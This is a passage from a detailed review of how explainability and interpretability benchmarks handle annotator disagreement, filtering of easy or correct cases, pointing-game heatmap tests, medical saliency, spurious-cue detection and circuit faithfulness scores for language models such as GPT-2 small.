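Suppose the majority label is "contradiction". A model might answer "neutral" because "A boat" could refer to a different boat in each sentence, and an explanation method might correctly highlight those words. The highlight would score zero because it shares no words with the reference. Highlighting "Pacific" and "Atlantic" instead would have earned full marks, even though it would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

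More annotators would not fix this. e-SNLI has three explanations for each validation and test pair, but all three annotators had to explain the same given label.

Bowman and colleagues knew about the problem and used photo captions partly so that workers would assume both sentences described the same scene. They say this greatly reduced the ambiguity, but later relabelling showed that some remained.

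### Relabelling the disputed pairs

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs to build ChaosNLI. They chose pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed, so ChaosNLI leaves out the pairs that had no majority.

In one SNLI pair, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Five annotators originally voted three to two for entailment, but 100 new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral. Other pairs had a clear answer that the original majority had missed. Three of five original annotators said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

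The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The SNLI changes amount to 3.8% of the full development set, so labels that a larger panel would overturn were more common than pairs left without a label by the original vote.

ChaosNLI has labels but no explanations. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduces LiveNLI, in which people chose their own labels for 122 MNLI pairs and explained them, with at least ten explanations per pair. Sixty of the pairs had no majority label in MNLI, so standard evaluations discard them.

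A single reference would keep only one of the answers that three annotators gave for the following item. The premise says that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis says that he has a very large pundit following because of this view. One annotator took "most pundits" to mean a large following and chose entailment. Another chose neutral because "most" could mean two out of three. A third chose contradiction, on the grounds that nobody gains a large following overnight from one event.

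### Is the disagreement mostly error?

If annotators disagree mostly because somebody was careless, dropping disputed items removes noise. There is some evidence for this. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts that a model had apparently misclassified, and judged the human label problematic in 335. But they looked only at posts where the model and the label disagreed, and the problems they list include inconsistent boundaries between offensive and hateful posts, which ambiguity could equally explain.

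*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers a more direct test. Four people labeled 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs and explained each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

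Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators identified errors of their own in 37.6% of the items, but much of the disagreement remained after these were removed. Counting the different labels on each item, the annotators had originally given 878 across the 500 items, 378 more than if they had agreed on every item. Their second look removed 129 labels, so at least 249 of the extra labels remained. Errors the annotators recognised themselves therefore explain at most about a third of the extra labels.

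When the other three annotators judged the labels instead, 642 passed, leaving at least 142 extra. Error would then be the larger part, at up to 62%. But a label needed approval from two of the three, so this is another majority vote, which can reject a reasonable minority reading. The two standards can also conflict. One annotator decided that a price of "5 or 6 cents" contradicted a claim that the item could cost as much as $5. That annotator later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it.

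Carelessness is also a poor explanation for the disagreement in ChaosNLI. Nie and colleagues mixed in pairs with known answers and blocked annotators who kept getting them wrong. The remaining annotators averaged about 92% on these checks, so mistakes could explain a few votes in 100 but are unlikely to explain an even split. In LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues found only six responses, on three pairs, where the explanation showed that the annotator had misread the text.

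For hate speech, the evidence is weaker than it appears. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts on which annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58% of pairs of annotators who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. They conclude that people read the same evidence but set different thresholds. However, Mathew and colleagues had asked for highlights that could justify the final label, and could not always get them from the original annotator. Someone who voted "offensive" may therefore have been marking the evidence for "hateful", which would make the highlights more alike.

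*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures how well 13 language models agree with human annotators. On tasks where people were fairly consistent, the models' average agreement with a third person was 0.89 when two other people agreed on a text and 0.66 when they did not. The paper attributes much of this drop to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. Some of the drop is to be expected, though, because a model is less likely to match a third person on a text that divided the other two.

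These studies suggest that error is common enough to justify checking disputed items, but not common enough to justify discarding them all. A vote doesn't show whether a dissenting label is a mistake or another reasonable reading. *X-MuTeST* raised agreement by giving its annotators more guidance and having them annotate the data again. This could have corrected mistakes, taught annotators to suppress a reasonable reading, or both.

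### Scoring explanations on disputed items

No published study appears to score the same explanation method separately on agreed and disputed items, which is the comparison that matters most here. The closest work compares human explanations. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI into eight types of reasoning, such as relying on background knowledge or noticing that the premise doesn't mention something, and measures how often two annotators' explanations of the same item had the same type.

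| How four annotators' labels split | Same type, VariErr | Same type, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 76% | 62% |
| Three to one | 60% | 56% |
| Two to two | 56% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 50% | 54% |

The drop is clear in VariErr and slight in LiveNLI. The top row may matter more to benchmark builders. Even when all four people chose the same label, between a quarter and two fifths of the pairs of explanations used different types of reasoning, so removing items with disputed labels does not ensure that each remaining item has one right explanation.

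For models, the available results by annotator agreement cover only label accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a BERT model on HateXplain's majority labels, and it was right on 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones. About half of the test posts were disputed, so reporting only the unanimous ones would inflate accuracy by 11 points. Nie and colleagues found a larger drop in ChaosNLI, from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Explanation scores don't necessarily fall along with label accuracy.

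Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, kept the disagreement in the reference instead. They compared the usual majority highlight, which contains the words most annotators marked, with a "soft" highlight that weights each word by how many annotators marked it. For one HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration, two annotators chose "hateful" and one chose "offensive". Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked "idiot", so the majority highlight omits the word that best fits that label.

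Models that learned from soft labels and highlights often scored better, but not always. With one training method, the score for matching individual words rose from 0.651 to 0.681, while a stricter overlap score fell from 0.539 to 0.530. Muscato and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the hard and soft versions on HateXplain, and did not report separate results for agreed and disputed posts.

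*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) gives written explanations credit for acknowledging ambiguity, as judged by GPT-4o and two people. An explanation of the boat pair would get credit for mentioning both readings, but this still measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Faithfulness should be easier to measure on disputed items than on FEVER's missing claims, because a disputed pair usually contains evidence that a researcher can delete. SNLI's public download still includes the undecided pairs, so a researcher could compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency on them without hiring annotators. The doubts about deletion-based scores would apply there too.

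## Image heatmaps tested on clear objects and known flaws

People disagree far less about whether a photograph contains a dog than about whether a sentence is offensive. Many photo collections also include boxes or outlines that annotators drew around the objects. Image benchmarks can use these markings as a ready-made reference answer, so a heatmap for "dog" should be hottest on the dog.

### Heatmaps and the pointing game

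An image classifier gives a confidence for each label it knows, and a heatmap shows in hot colours which parts of the image mattered most to one of those labels. The simplest heatmaps apply the gradient method described earlier to pixels instead of words. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight and combine maps from inside the network, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Score-CAM instead masks the image with each map in turn and gives more weight to the maps that keep the model confident.

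*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. Researchers take a label present in the image, find the hottest point of its heatmap, and count a hit if that point falls on or within 15 pixels of any annotated object with that label. The paper calls the game "trivial" when one large object dominates the picture, so it also reports scores on a difficult subset, where the target objects cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present. The scores below are for the GoogLeNet network on 4,952 everyday photographs.

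| Where the method points | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% |
| Deconvolution, an early heatmap method | 74.3% | 49.4% |
| CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM | 80.8% | 61.9% |
| The paper's own method | 85.1% | 72.3% |

Always pointing at the centre of the image scores almost 70%, because photographers tend to put their subject there. The paper's own method leads CAM by 4 points on all images and by 10 on the difficult ones, so including the easy images hides most of the difference.

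### Large objects, several objects and Score-CAM's filter

If an object fills 80% of a picture, a random point hits it 80% of the time. Several objects with the same label cause a different problem. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs and the model relies only on the left one. If any dog counts, a heatmap that is hottest on the right dog scores a hit even though the model didn't use that dog. If only the right dog has a box, a correct heatmap scores a miss.

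Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, started from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and removed every image whose object occupied more than 50% of the picture. "For convenience", they also kept only images with a single box for the target label. They then drew 500 of the remaining images at random. Their stated reason for the size limit is sound, since large objects are common in ImageNet and are a weak test of a heatmap's precision. They do not report how many images this filtering removed.

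A filter like this can remove both easy and hard cases. Suppose a method scores 70% on the half of the images that pass, 95% on the 30% with a large object, and 40% on the 20% with several objects. Its overall average is 71.5%, so inflation is −1.5 points. The published score would be about right overall but would not show that the method usually fails on a fifth of the images.

Wang and colleagues used an energy-based pointing game, which measures the share of a heatmap's heat that falls inside the box around the object. Score-CAM scored 63.7%, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 41.3% for a simple gradient method. A uniform heatmap would score the share of the image that the box covers. The paper doesn't give that share, so readers can't tell whether 41.3% is better than a uniform heatmap would score.

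The paper also presents Score-CAM as good at highlighting several objects of the same kind, whereas Grad-CAM tends to highlight only one. But it supports this only with example pictures, because the filter excluded such images from the score.

Later papers copied the test. *Shap-CAM* (2022) repeats the one-box rule, again "for convenience". *IS-CAM* (2020) describes its 2,000 ImageNet images only as randomly selected. On the same type of network, it reports 43.07% for Score-CAM and 42.69% for Grad-CAM, which cuts Score-CAM's lead from almost 16 points to less than half a point. The filter may not be the main reason, since adding large objects back should raise scores, and both methods scored lower. Differences in how the two teams computed the heatmaps are at least as likely an explanation.

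### What image benchmarks do now

Recent work has fixed some of this. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that a random point scores about 0.61 in the pointing game when objects are marked with boxes. They therefore added pixel-level outlines of the objects. Grad-CAM and related methods had led on most networks when scored with boxes, but the outlines showed that much of this lead came from the test being too easy. *READ* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for video, includes control maps that ignore the video's content, because annotated objects tend to be near the centre of the frame.

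Even the definition of the hottest point can favour some methods. LIME scores whole patches of an image, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest score. A widely used software package counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picks one of them at random, which removes most of LIME's advantage.

Another approach is to build images in which size and number cannot vary. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a grid version of the pointing game, which tiles photographs of different classes into one large picture and measures how much of the heat falls in the right tile. In a three-by-three grid, a blank map would score 11%. The grid uses only photographs that the model classifies confidently, so the model is unlikely to find evidence for one class in another class's tile. In one grid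 with two dogs of different breeds, however, the second dog affected the model's confidence in the first dog's breed, so heat on the "wrong" dog may have been faithful.

Filtering by correctness is also still common. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compare 15 methods on nine measures, including the pointing game, but explain only images that the model classified correctly. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) gives the usual reason, that the bounding box marks the object named by the true label. If a model classifies a bicycle as a person, there is no box for "person" to check the explanation against.

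Some large benchmarks don't use boxes. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applies 20 measures to 17 methods, and none of the measures checks location. But the measures often disagree. For Score-CAM and three other methods, they agreed on a rank significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. A researcher who reports one or two measures could therefore favour a method by choosing measures on which it ranks well, much as a filter can favour one.

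A faithful heatmap still scores badly in any pointing game if the model relies on the object's surroundings, such as the patch of sky around a bird. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports pointing-game results but acknowledges this problem.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Medical images are a harder test because the target can be small, faint and irregular. Heatmaps could help doctors see whether a model relies on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists, using models that detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely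 experts agree.

Saporta and colleagues used two scores, the pointing game's hit rate and the area shared by the heatmap's hot region and the outline, divided by the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on findings that were small or had complex shapes. For instance, a collapsed lung may show up only as a thin strip of air along the chest wall, while an enlarged heart is a big, compact target. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident.

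The filter that removes large objects makes a test harder, and the X-ray study supports the worry that large targets make a method look better than it is. Keeping only confident predictions probably makes a test easier. A doctor is more likely to consult a heatmap when the model is unsure, which is when the heatmap is least likely to be in the right place.

The researchers released the images and outlines as a dataset called CheXlocalize, which has a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. It has outlines for ten of the 14 labels the models predict. The four labels without outlines are pneumonia, fracture, abnormalities of the lining of the lung other than fluid, and "no finding", which has none for the same reason that FEVER's "not enough info" claims have no highlights.

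In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) built a model that makes it easier to tell whether the heatmap or the model is at fault when a heatmap matches an outline poorly. It cuts each X-ray into 64 squares, judges each one separately and averages the results, so each square's contribution is known exactly. Its maps hit the outlined finding 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on a standard network. Since the maps follow directly from the model's arithmetic, the model may have missed the finding or used evidence outside the outline in the remaining cases. Wienholt and colleagues note that earlier chest X-ray models had relied on the small "L" and "R" markers that label the patient's left and right sides.

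### False cues that the tester does not know about

Researchers often present heatmaps as a way to catch models that rely on such markers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether this works when the viewer has not been told what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets they added a false cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class.

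They counted a model as flawed only if adding the cue to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time. A normal model had to switch less than 10% of the time. They then scored each heatmap's similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and scores below about 0.4 are weak. The table gives the range across four heatmap methods.

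| Task | Flawed model, tag | Normal model, tag | Flawed model, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

A benchmark of known, visible flaws would report only the first column of numbers, which looks encouraging. The second column shows that heatmaps also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. For dogs, the two ranges are nearly the same, so a highlighted tag is little evidence of whether the model uses it. The last column shows that the methods failed on blur even though the experimenters knew exactly where it was. However, another table in the appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same blur comparison on bone age, and the paper does not explain the difference.

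The first column also depends on knowledge a real tester would lack. The experimenters chose images that contained the tag and asked for the heatmap of the class it pointed to. If a tag appears on one X-ray in 100, someone who checks 50 at random has a 60% chance of never seeing it. Blur is even harder to identify, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what kind it is. A warm background could mean blur, grass or nothing important. Auditors of language models have the same difficulty when they do not know what they are looking for.

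Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, but it did not detect the blur. A related method, ACE, finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

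They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew about possible false cues. Without explanations, the median rating for flawed models was 4. Among people who did not know about the cues, it was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Only people who both knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the flawed models, with a median rating of 2.

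*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It finds that explanations often contain information about a model's reliance on an unknown cue, but in a form that people usually cannot see. If so, software might be able to use heatmaps that don't help a human reader. But to learn to tell flawed models from sound ones, the software would need examples from models already known to be one or the other.

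### HIVE's bird photographs

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid a test that people could pass without using the explanation. They showed participants four heatmaps of one image, each for a different label the model had considered, and asked which label was correct. If the image showed an everyday object and the labels were visible, anyone could recognise the object and ignore the heatmaps. So Kim and colleagues hid the labels and used photographs of 200 bird species, which few non-experts can name. They also ran a version with ordinary ImageNet photographs and hidden labels.

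Fifty people took part in each study. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they chose the correct species 71% of the time when the model had been right and 26% when it had been wrong (guessing would give 25%). When the model is wrong, faithful heatmaps should lead people to its wrong answer, so the 26% is weaker evidence against the heatmaps than it seems. Kim and colleagues also asked which species the model had chosen, and participants got this right 69% of the time for correct predictions and 54% for incorrect ones. If a model is right about 80% of birds, testing only on those birds would inflate this score by about three points.

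Using bird photographs mainly stopped people from relying on what they already knew. It did not make the task harder overall, since the figure for correct predictions was 71% on birds and 51% on ImageNet. The photographs also normally show one bird each, so they don't test how people handle images with several objects of the same kind.

In another test, participants saw one prediction at a time with its heatmap. They believed 72% of the correct bird predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well each heatmap did in the pointing game.

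## Circuits tested where the model answers correctly

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them to produce an answer. Researchers who study circuits try to find out how by switching off parts of a network and seeing how the output changes. They usually choose tasks that the model does well, and one benchmark also drops individual examples that the model gets wrong.

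### The indirect object task

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences about two people. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most likely wrong answer is "John", the subject.

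Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random single-token names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. To find the ones that matter, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, then checked how the model's output changed. This is called mean ablation. The average keeps the grammar of the sentence but loses the information about which name occurs twice.

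Their circuit contains 26 heads, and its main groups carry out three steps:

1. Find the name that occurs twice.
2. Steer attention away from that name.
3. Copy the other name to the output.

Wang and colleagues then ablated every head outside the circuit. On average, the full model had scored the right name 3.56 logits above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scored it about 3.10 logits above, or 87% as much. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. For some sets of heads, the two then behaved very differently, so the circuit is incomplete.

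### The faithfulness ratio

Later researchers often turn this comparison into a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the average lead of the right answer over a chosen wrong one, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the leads are 3.5 for the full network, 3.0 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty network, then f = (3.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or about 0.83. A ratio of 1 means the circuit has the same average lead as the full network.

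The ratio can go above 1, because a circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. A circuit that turns one of the model's mistakes into a correct answer gets a higher ratio, even though it reproduces the model less well. Mueller and colleagues partly deal with this by reporting two summary scores, one that rewards a high ratio and one that penalises any distance from 1. But both scores are calculated from averages, so a circuit that favours the right answer too strongly on some prompts and too weakly on others can still look faithful.

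### Which models and tasks the benchmark keeps

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular quantity. Its four language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) are all small by current standards. The circuit track does not use every model on every task.

| Task | What the model must do | Models with circuit results |
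|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Complete the sentence with the right name | All four |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama |
| Colour questions | Pick the colour stated in the question from four options | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| ARC Easy | Answer multiple-choice school science questions | Llama, Gemma |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder questions of the same kind | Llama |

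Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that MIB and the shared task, a competition based on it, focus on pairings of a model and a task where the model is at least 75% accurate. This model-correctness rule, applied to whole tasks, leaves 11 of the 20 possible pairings.

Gemma and Qwen are missing from arithmetic for another reason. They split numbers into digits, so the answer 38 takes two tokens, while the circuit score is computed on only one. They would have failed the accuracy rule anyway, scoring 65% and 37% on addition and lower on subtraction.

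Mueller and colleagues built the indirect object prompts from 43 templates and 166 first names, and checked that every model reads each name as a single token. The results therefore do not show whether the same circuit handles names that a model splits into several tokens.

### Examples dropped because the model was wrong

MIB's other track, causal variable localization, goes further by filtering individual examples. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where a model stores the carried 1 when it adds 17 and 25. The tester runs the model on 17 + 25 (the base input) but replaces the activity at that location with the activity from 30 + 47 (the counterfactual input), where nothing carries. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

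For every task in this track, Mueller and colleagues drop each example where the model gives a wrong answer to the base input or to any of the counterfactual inputs used. This is reasonable because if the model gets 17 + 25 wrong, it is unclear what it should answer after the replacement. They suggest explaining the model's failures as a possible extension.

The paper's accuracy tables give a rough idea of how many examples this filtering removes. For the colour and science questions, the counterfactual inputs reorder the answers, replace the letters A to D with random letters, or do both. An example is kept only if the model answers the original and all three variants correctly, so the share kept cannot exceed the lowest of the four accuracies. If errors on the four versions were independent, the share would be the product of the accuracies. For addition, the estimate assumes one counterfactual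 per example.

| Task and model | Accuracy on the base input | Most that could remain | Remaining if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, Llama | 92% | 90% | 76% |
| Colour questions, Gemma | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Colour questions, Qwen | 100% | 52% | 31% |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 79% | 55% | 19% |
| Addition, Llama | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Addition, Gemma | 65% | 65% | 42% |

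The estimates in the last column are probably too low, because a model that answers one version of a question correctly is more likely to get the others right. They also assume that accuracy on the public test set holds for the rest of the data. If Mueller and colleagues applied the filter to each counterfactual separately, up to 63% of Gemma's ARC Easy pairs could remain instead of 55%.

The filter also removes questions that the model normally answers correctly. Gemma answers every colour question correctly in its normal form, but the filter removes at least 30% of them because Gemma fails when the letters change. In another task, about the country, continent and language of cities, Llama is right 66.5% of the time and Gemma 70.5%, so the filter removes about three in ten examples even before the counterfactuals are considered.

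These losses leave a lot of room for error in the scores. The benchmark's best method overall, distributed alignment search, learns from examples which directions in a model's activity represent a given quantity. At its best layer, it located Gemma's ARC Easy answer with 94% accuracy. If that figure covers 55% of the questions, the score on all of them could be anywhere from 52% to 97%, using the bounds from the first section.

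### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its correct answers. It defines error agreement as the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives.

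They began with GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using Wang and colleagues' circuit and three that algorithms had found. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. All three algorithms selected connections to match the model's full output, with no reward for right answers. The table shows the results under mean ablation.

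| Circuit | Faithfulness ratio | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Zhang and colleagues restrict the model's and the circuit's answers to the two names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error must give the right answer. Wang and colleagues' circuit does so for about 85% of the model's errors. Someone who used it to find out why the model gave the wrong name would usually be studying a mechanism that gives the right one.

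An average over all prompts hides this because the errors are rare. In a separate test on 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, and the 26-head circuit reproduced 32 of them. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.3% of the other 25,775 prompts, so overall agreement was 98.6%. If it had reproduced none of the errors, overall agreement would still have been 98.5%.

Leaving out these errors causes very little inflation, by the definition in the first section, but it causes much more on tasks where the model is often wrong. The next table compares the indirect object task with two others that Zhang and colleagues tested. In the docstring task, a small model has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. The ARC Challenge circuit keeps 1% of Gemma's connections.

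| Setting | Model's error rate | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Agreement on all prompts | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, 26-head circuit | 0.9% | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% | 0.7 points |
| Docstring, hand-built circuit | 35.4% | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% | 14.6 points |
| ARC Challenge, Gemma | 40.4% | 80.3% | 54.4% | 69.8% | 10.5 points |

The indirect object circuit has the least inflation and the largest gap between successes and errors. Its 98.8% is a fair summary for typical prompts, but 15.2% is the relevant figure for investigating a mistake.

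### What counts as an error

GPT-2 small's error rate on the indirect object task depends heavily on the scoring. It is wrong less than 1% of the time when the scoring compares only the two names. When the model could output any token, Mueller and colleagues found errors on 8% of their prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy, or about 20% errors. The prompts differed, but the scoring probably explains much of the gap, because the right name gets an average probability of only 49% in Wang and colleagues' data. Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't count it as an error if the model continues "gave a drink to" with "the", since "the" is not one of the two options.

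The templates also keep errors rare. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design harder prompts, for instance by inserting "Mary had a good day" so that both names occur twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. The extra sentence alone was not the cause, because the error rate was 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead. They say their analysis does not cover the harder prompts and that they do not fully understand what happens inside the model on them.

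### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one position in the sentence, and chose 63. Adding these raised error agreement on the 26,000 held-out prompts from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.3% to 98.9%.

Adding any 63 heads might have helped, so Zhang and colleagues compared this result with random additions of a similar structure, which reached between 17% and 41%. Simply shifting the circuit's scores towards the subject's name reached 20% at the same correct agreement. The chosen additions also raised error agreement from 41% to 61% under resampling, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt instead of an average.

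This circuit is much larger, though, with 89 head-and-position pairs instead of 26. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement also fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point loss the researchers had planned to allow.

The added heads reveal a cause of error that the three-step account leaves out, the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model chooses "Courtney" instead of "Sara". When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Most of these corrections disappeared when they held fixed the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. So the object seems to affect the answer largely through heads that were already in the circuit, which now receive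 different information.

Giving errors more weight in a discovery algorithm helped less. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Close calls and other complications

Models often make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, and a small disturbance can flip such an answer whether it was right or wrong. Circuits might therefore miss errors only because errors tend to involve close scores. To check this, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer that had a similar gap between the model's top two scores.

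The gap between correct answers and errors shrank in several science-question settings and reversed in one. On ARC Challenge, a Llama circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of errors. For Gemma on ARC Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three circuit sizes. On the indirect object task, the 26-head circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Close calls therefore explain much of the gap on some science questions but very little of it for the indirect object circuit, which is the best known.

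The EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task was a clear exception under mean ablation. It reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, so leaving out the errors would have made it look slightly worse than it was. A small gap between the two rates can also reflect poor agreement on correct answers. Switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the hand-built docstring circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because its agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%.

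Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out cases. They dropped MIB's addition and colour questions because the public test sets contained only seven and five errors, so a single error would have changed error agreement by 14 or 20 points. They also dropped a task about comparing years, on which earlier work had reported no errors, and ran subtraction only on Llama because of the digit problem. Their results therefore provide little evidence about models that almost never fail at a task.

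A follow-up, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits of equal size. The researchers judged a circuit mainly by how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts, even when the model was wrong. A score based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. The researchers trace part of the problem to ablation, which gives the remaining heads inputs they would not normally receive. But each test set had only 100 prompts. At the error rate above, the model would get about one of 100 indirect object prompts wrong, so the comparison for that task is almost entirely about correct answers.

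### Toy tasks and the case for them

Mueller and colleagues argue that a mechanistic analysis is meaningful only if the model can generally do the task, including on the counterfactual inputs. This is convincing when the model performs at chance. GPT-2 small gets 23% on ARC when it has to choose one of the listed options, about what guessing among four would give, so it probably has no mechanism for answering science questions. The argument is weaker for Gemma on ARC Challenge, where accuracy is about 60%. Zhang and colleagues found circuits there without difficulty, and the 237 errors in the test set were enough to score.

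A 2023 critique from within AI safety research objected more broadly to how researchers choose tasks. It argued that people need interpretability mainly to find problems in high-stakes systems, but researchers kept studying simple tasks with no special relevance to safety. They also rarely explained why they had picked a task. If they try several and publish only the one that yields a neat circuit, the methods will look better than they are.

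The critique's other main point is that success on toy tasks is weak evidence that the methods would find the causes of failures in advanced systems. Anyone can guess a procedure for the indirect object task, and the researcher then only has to check whether the model follows it. But people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a simple program, so a person is unlikely to guess in advance why an advanced system fails.

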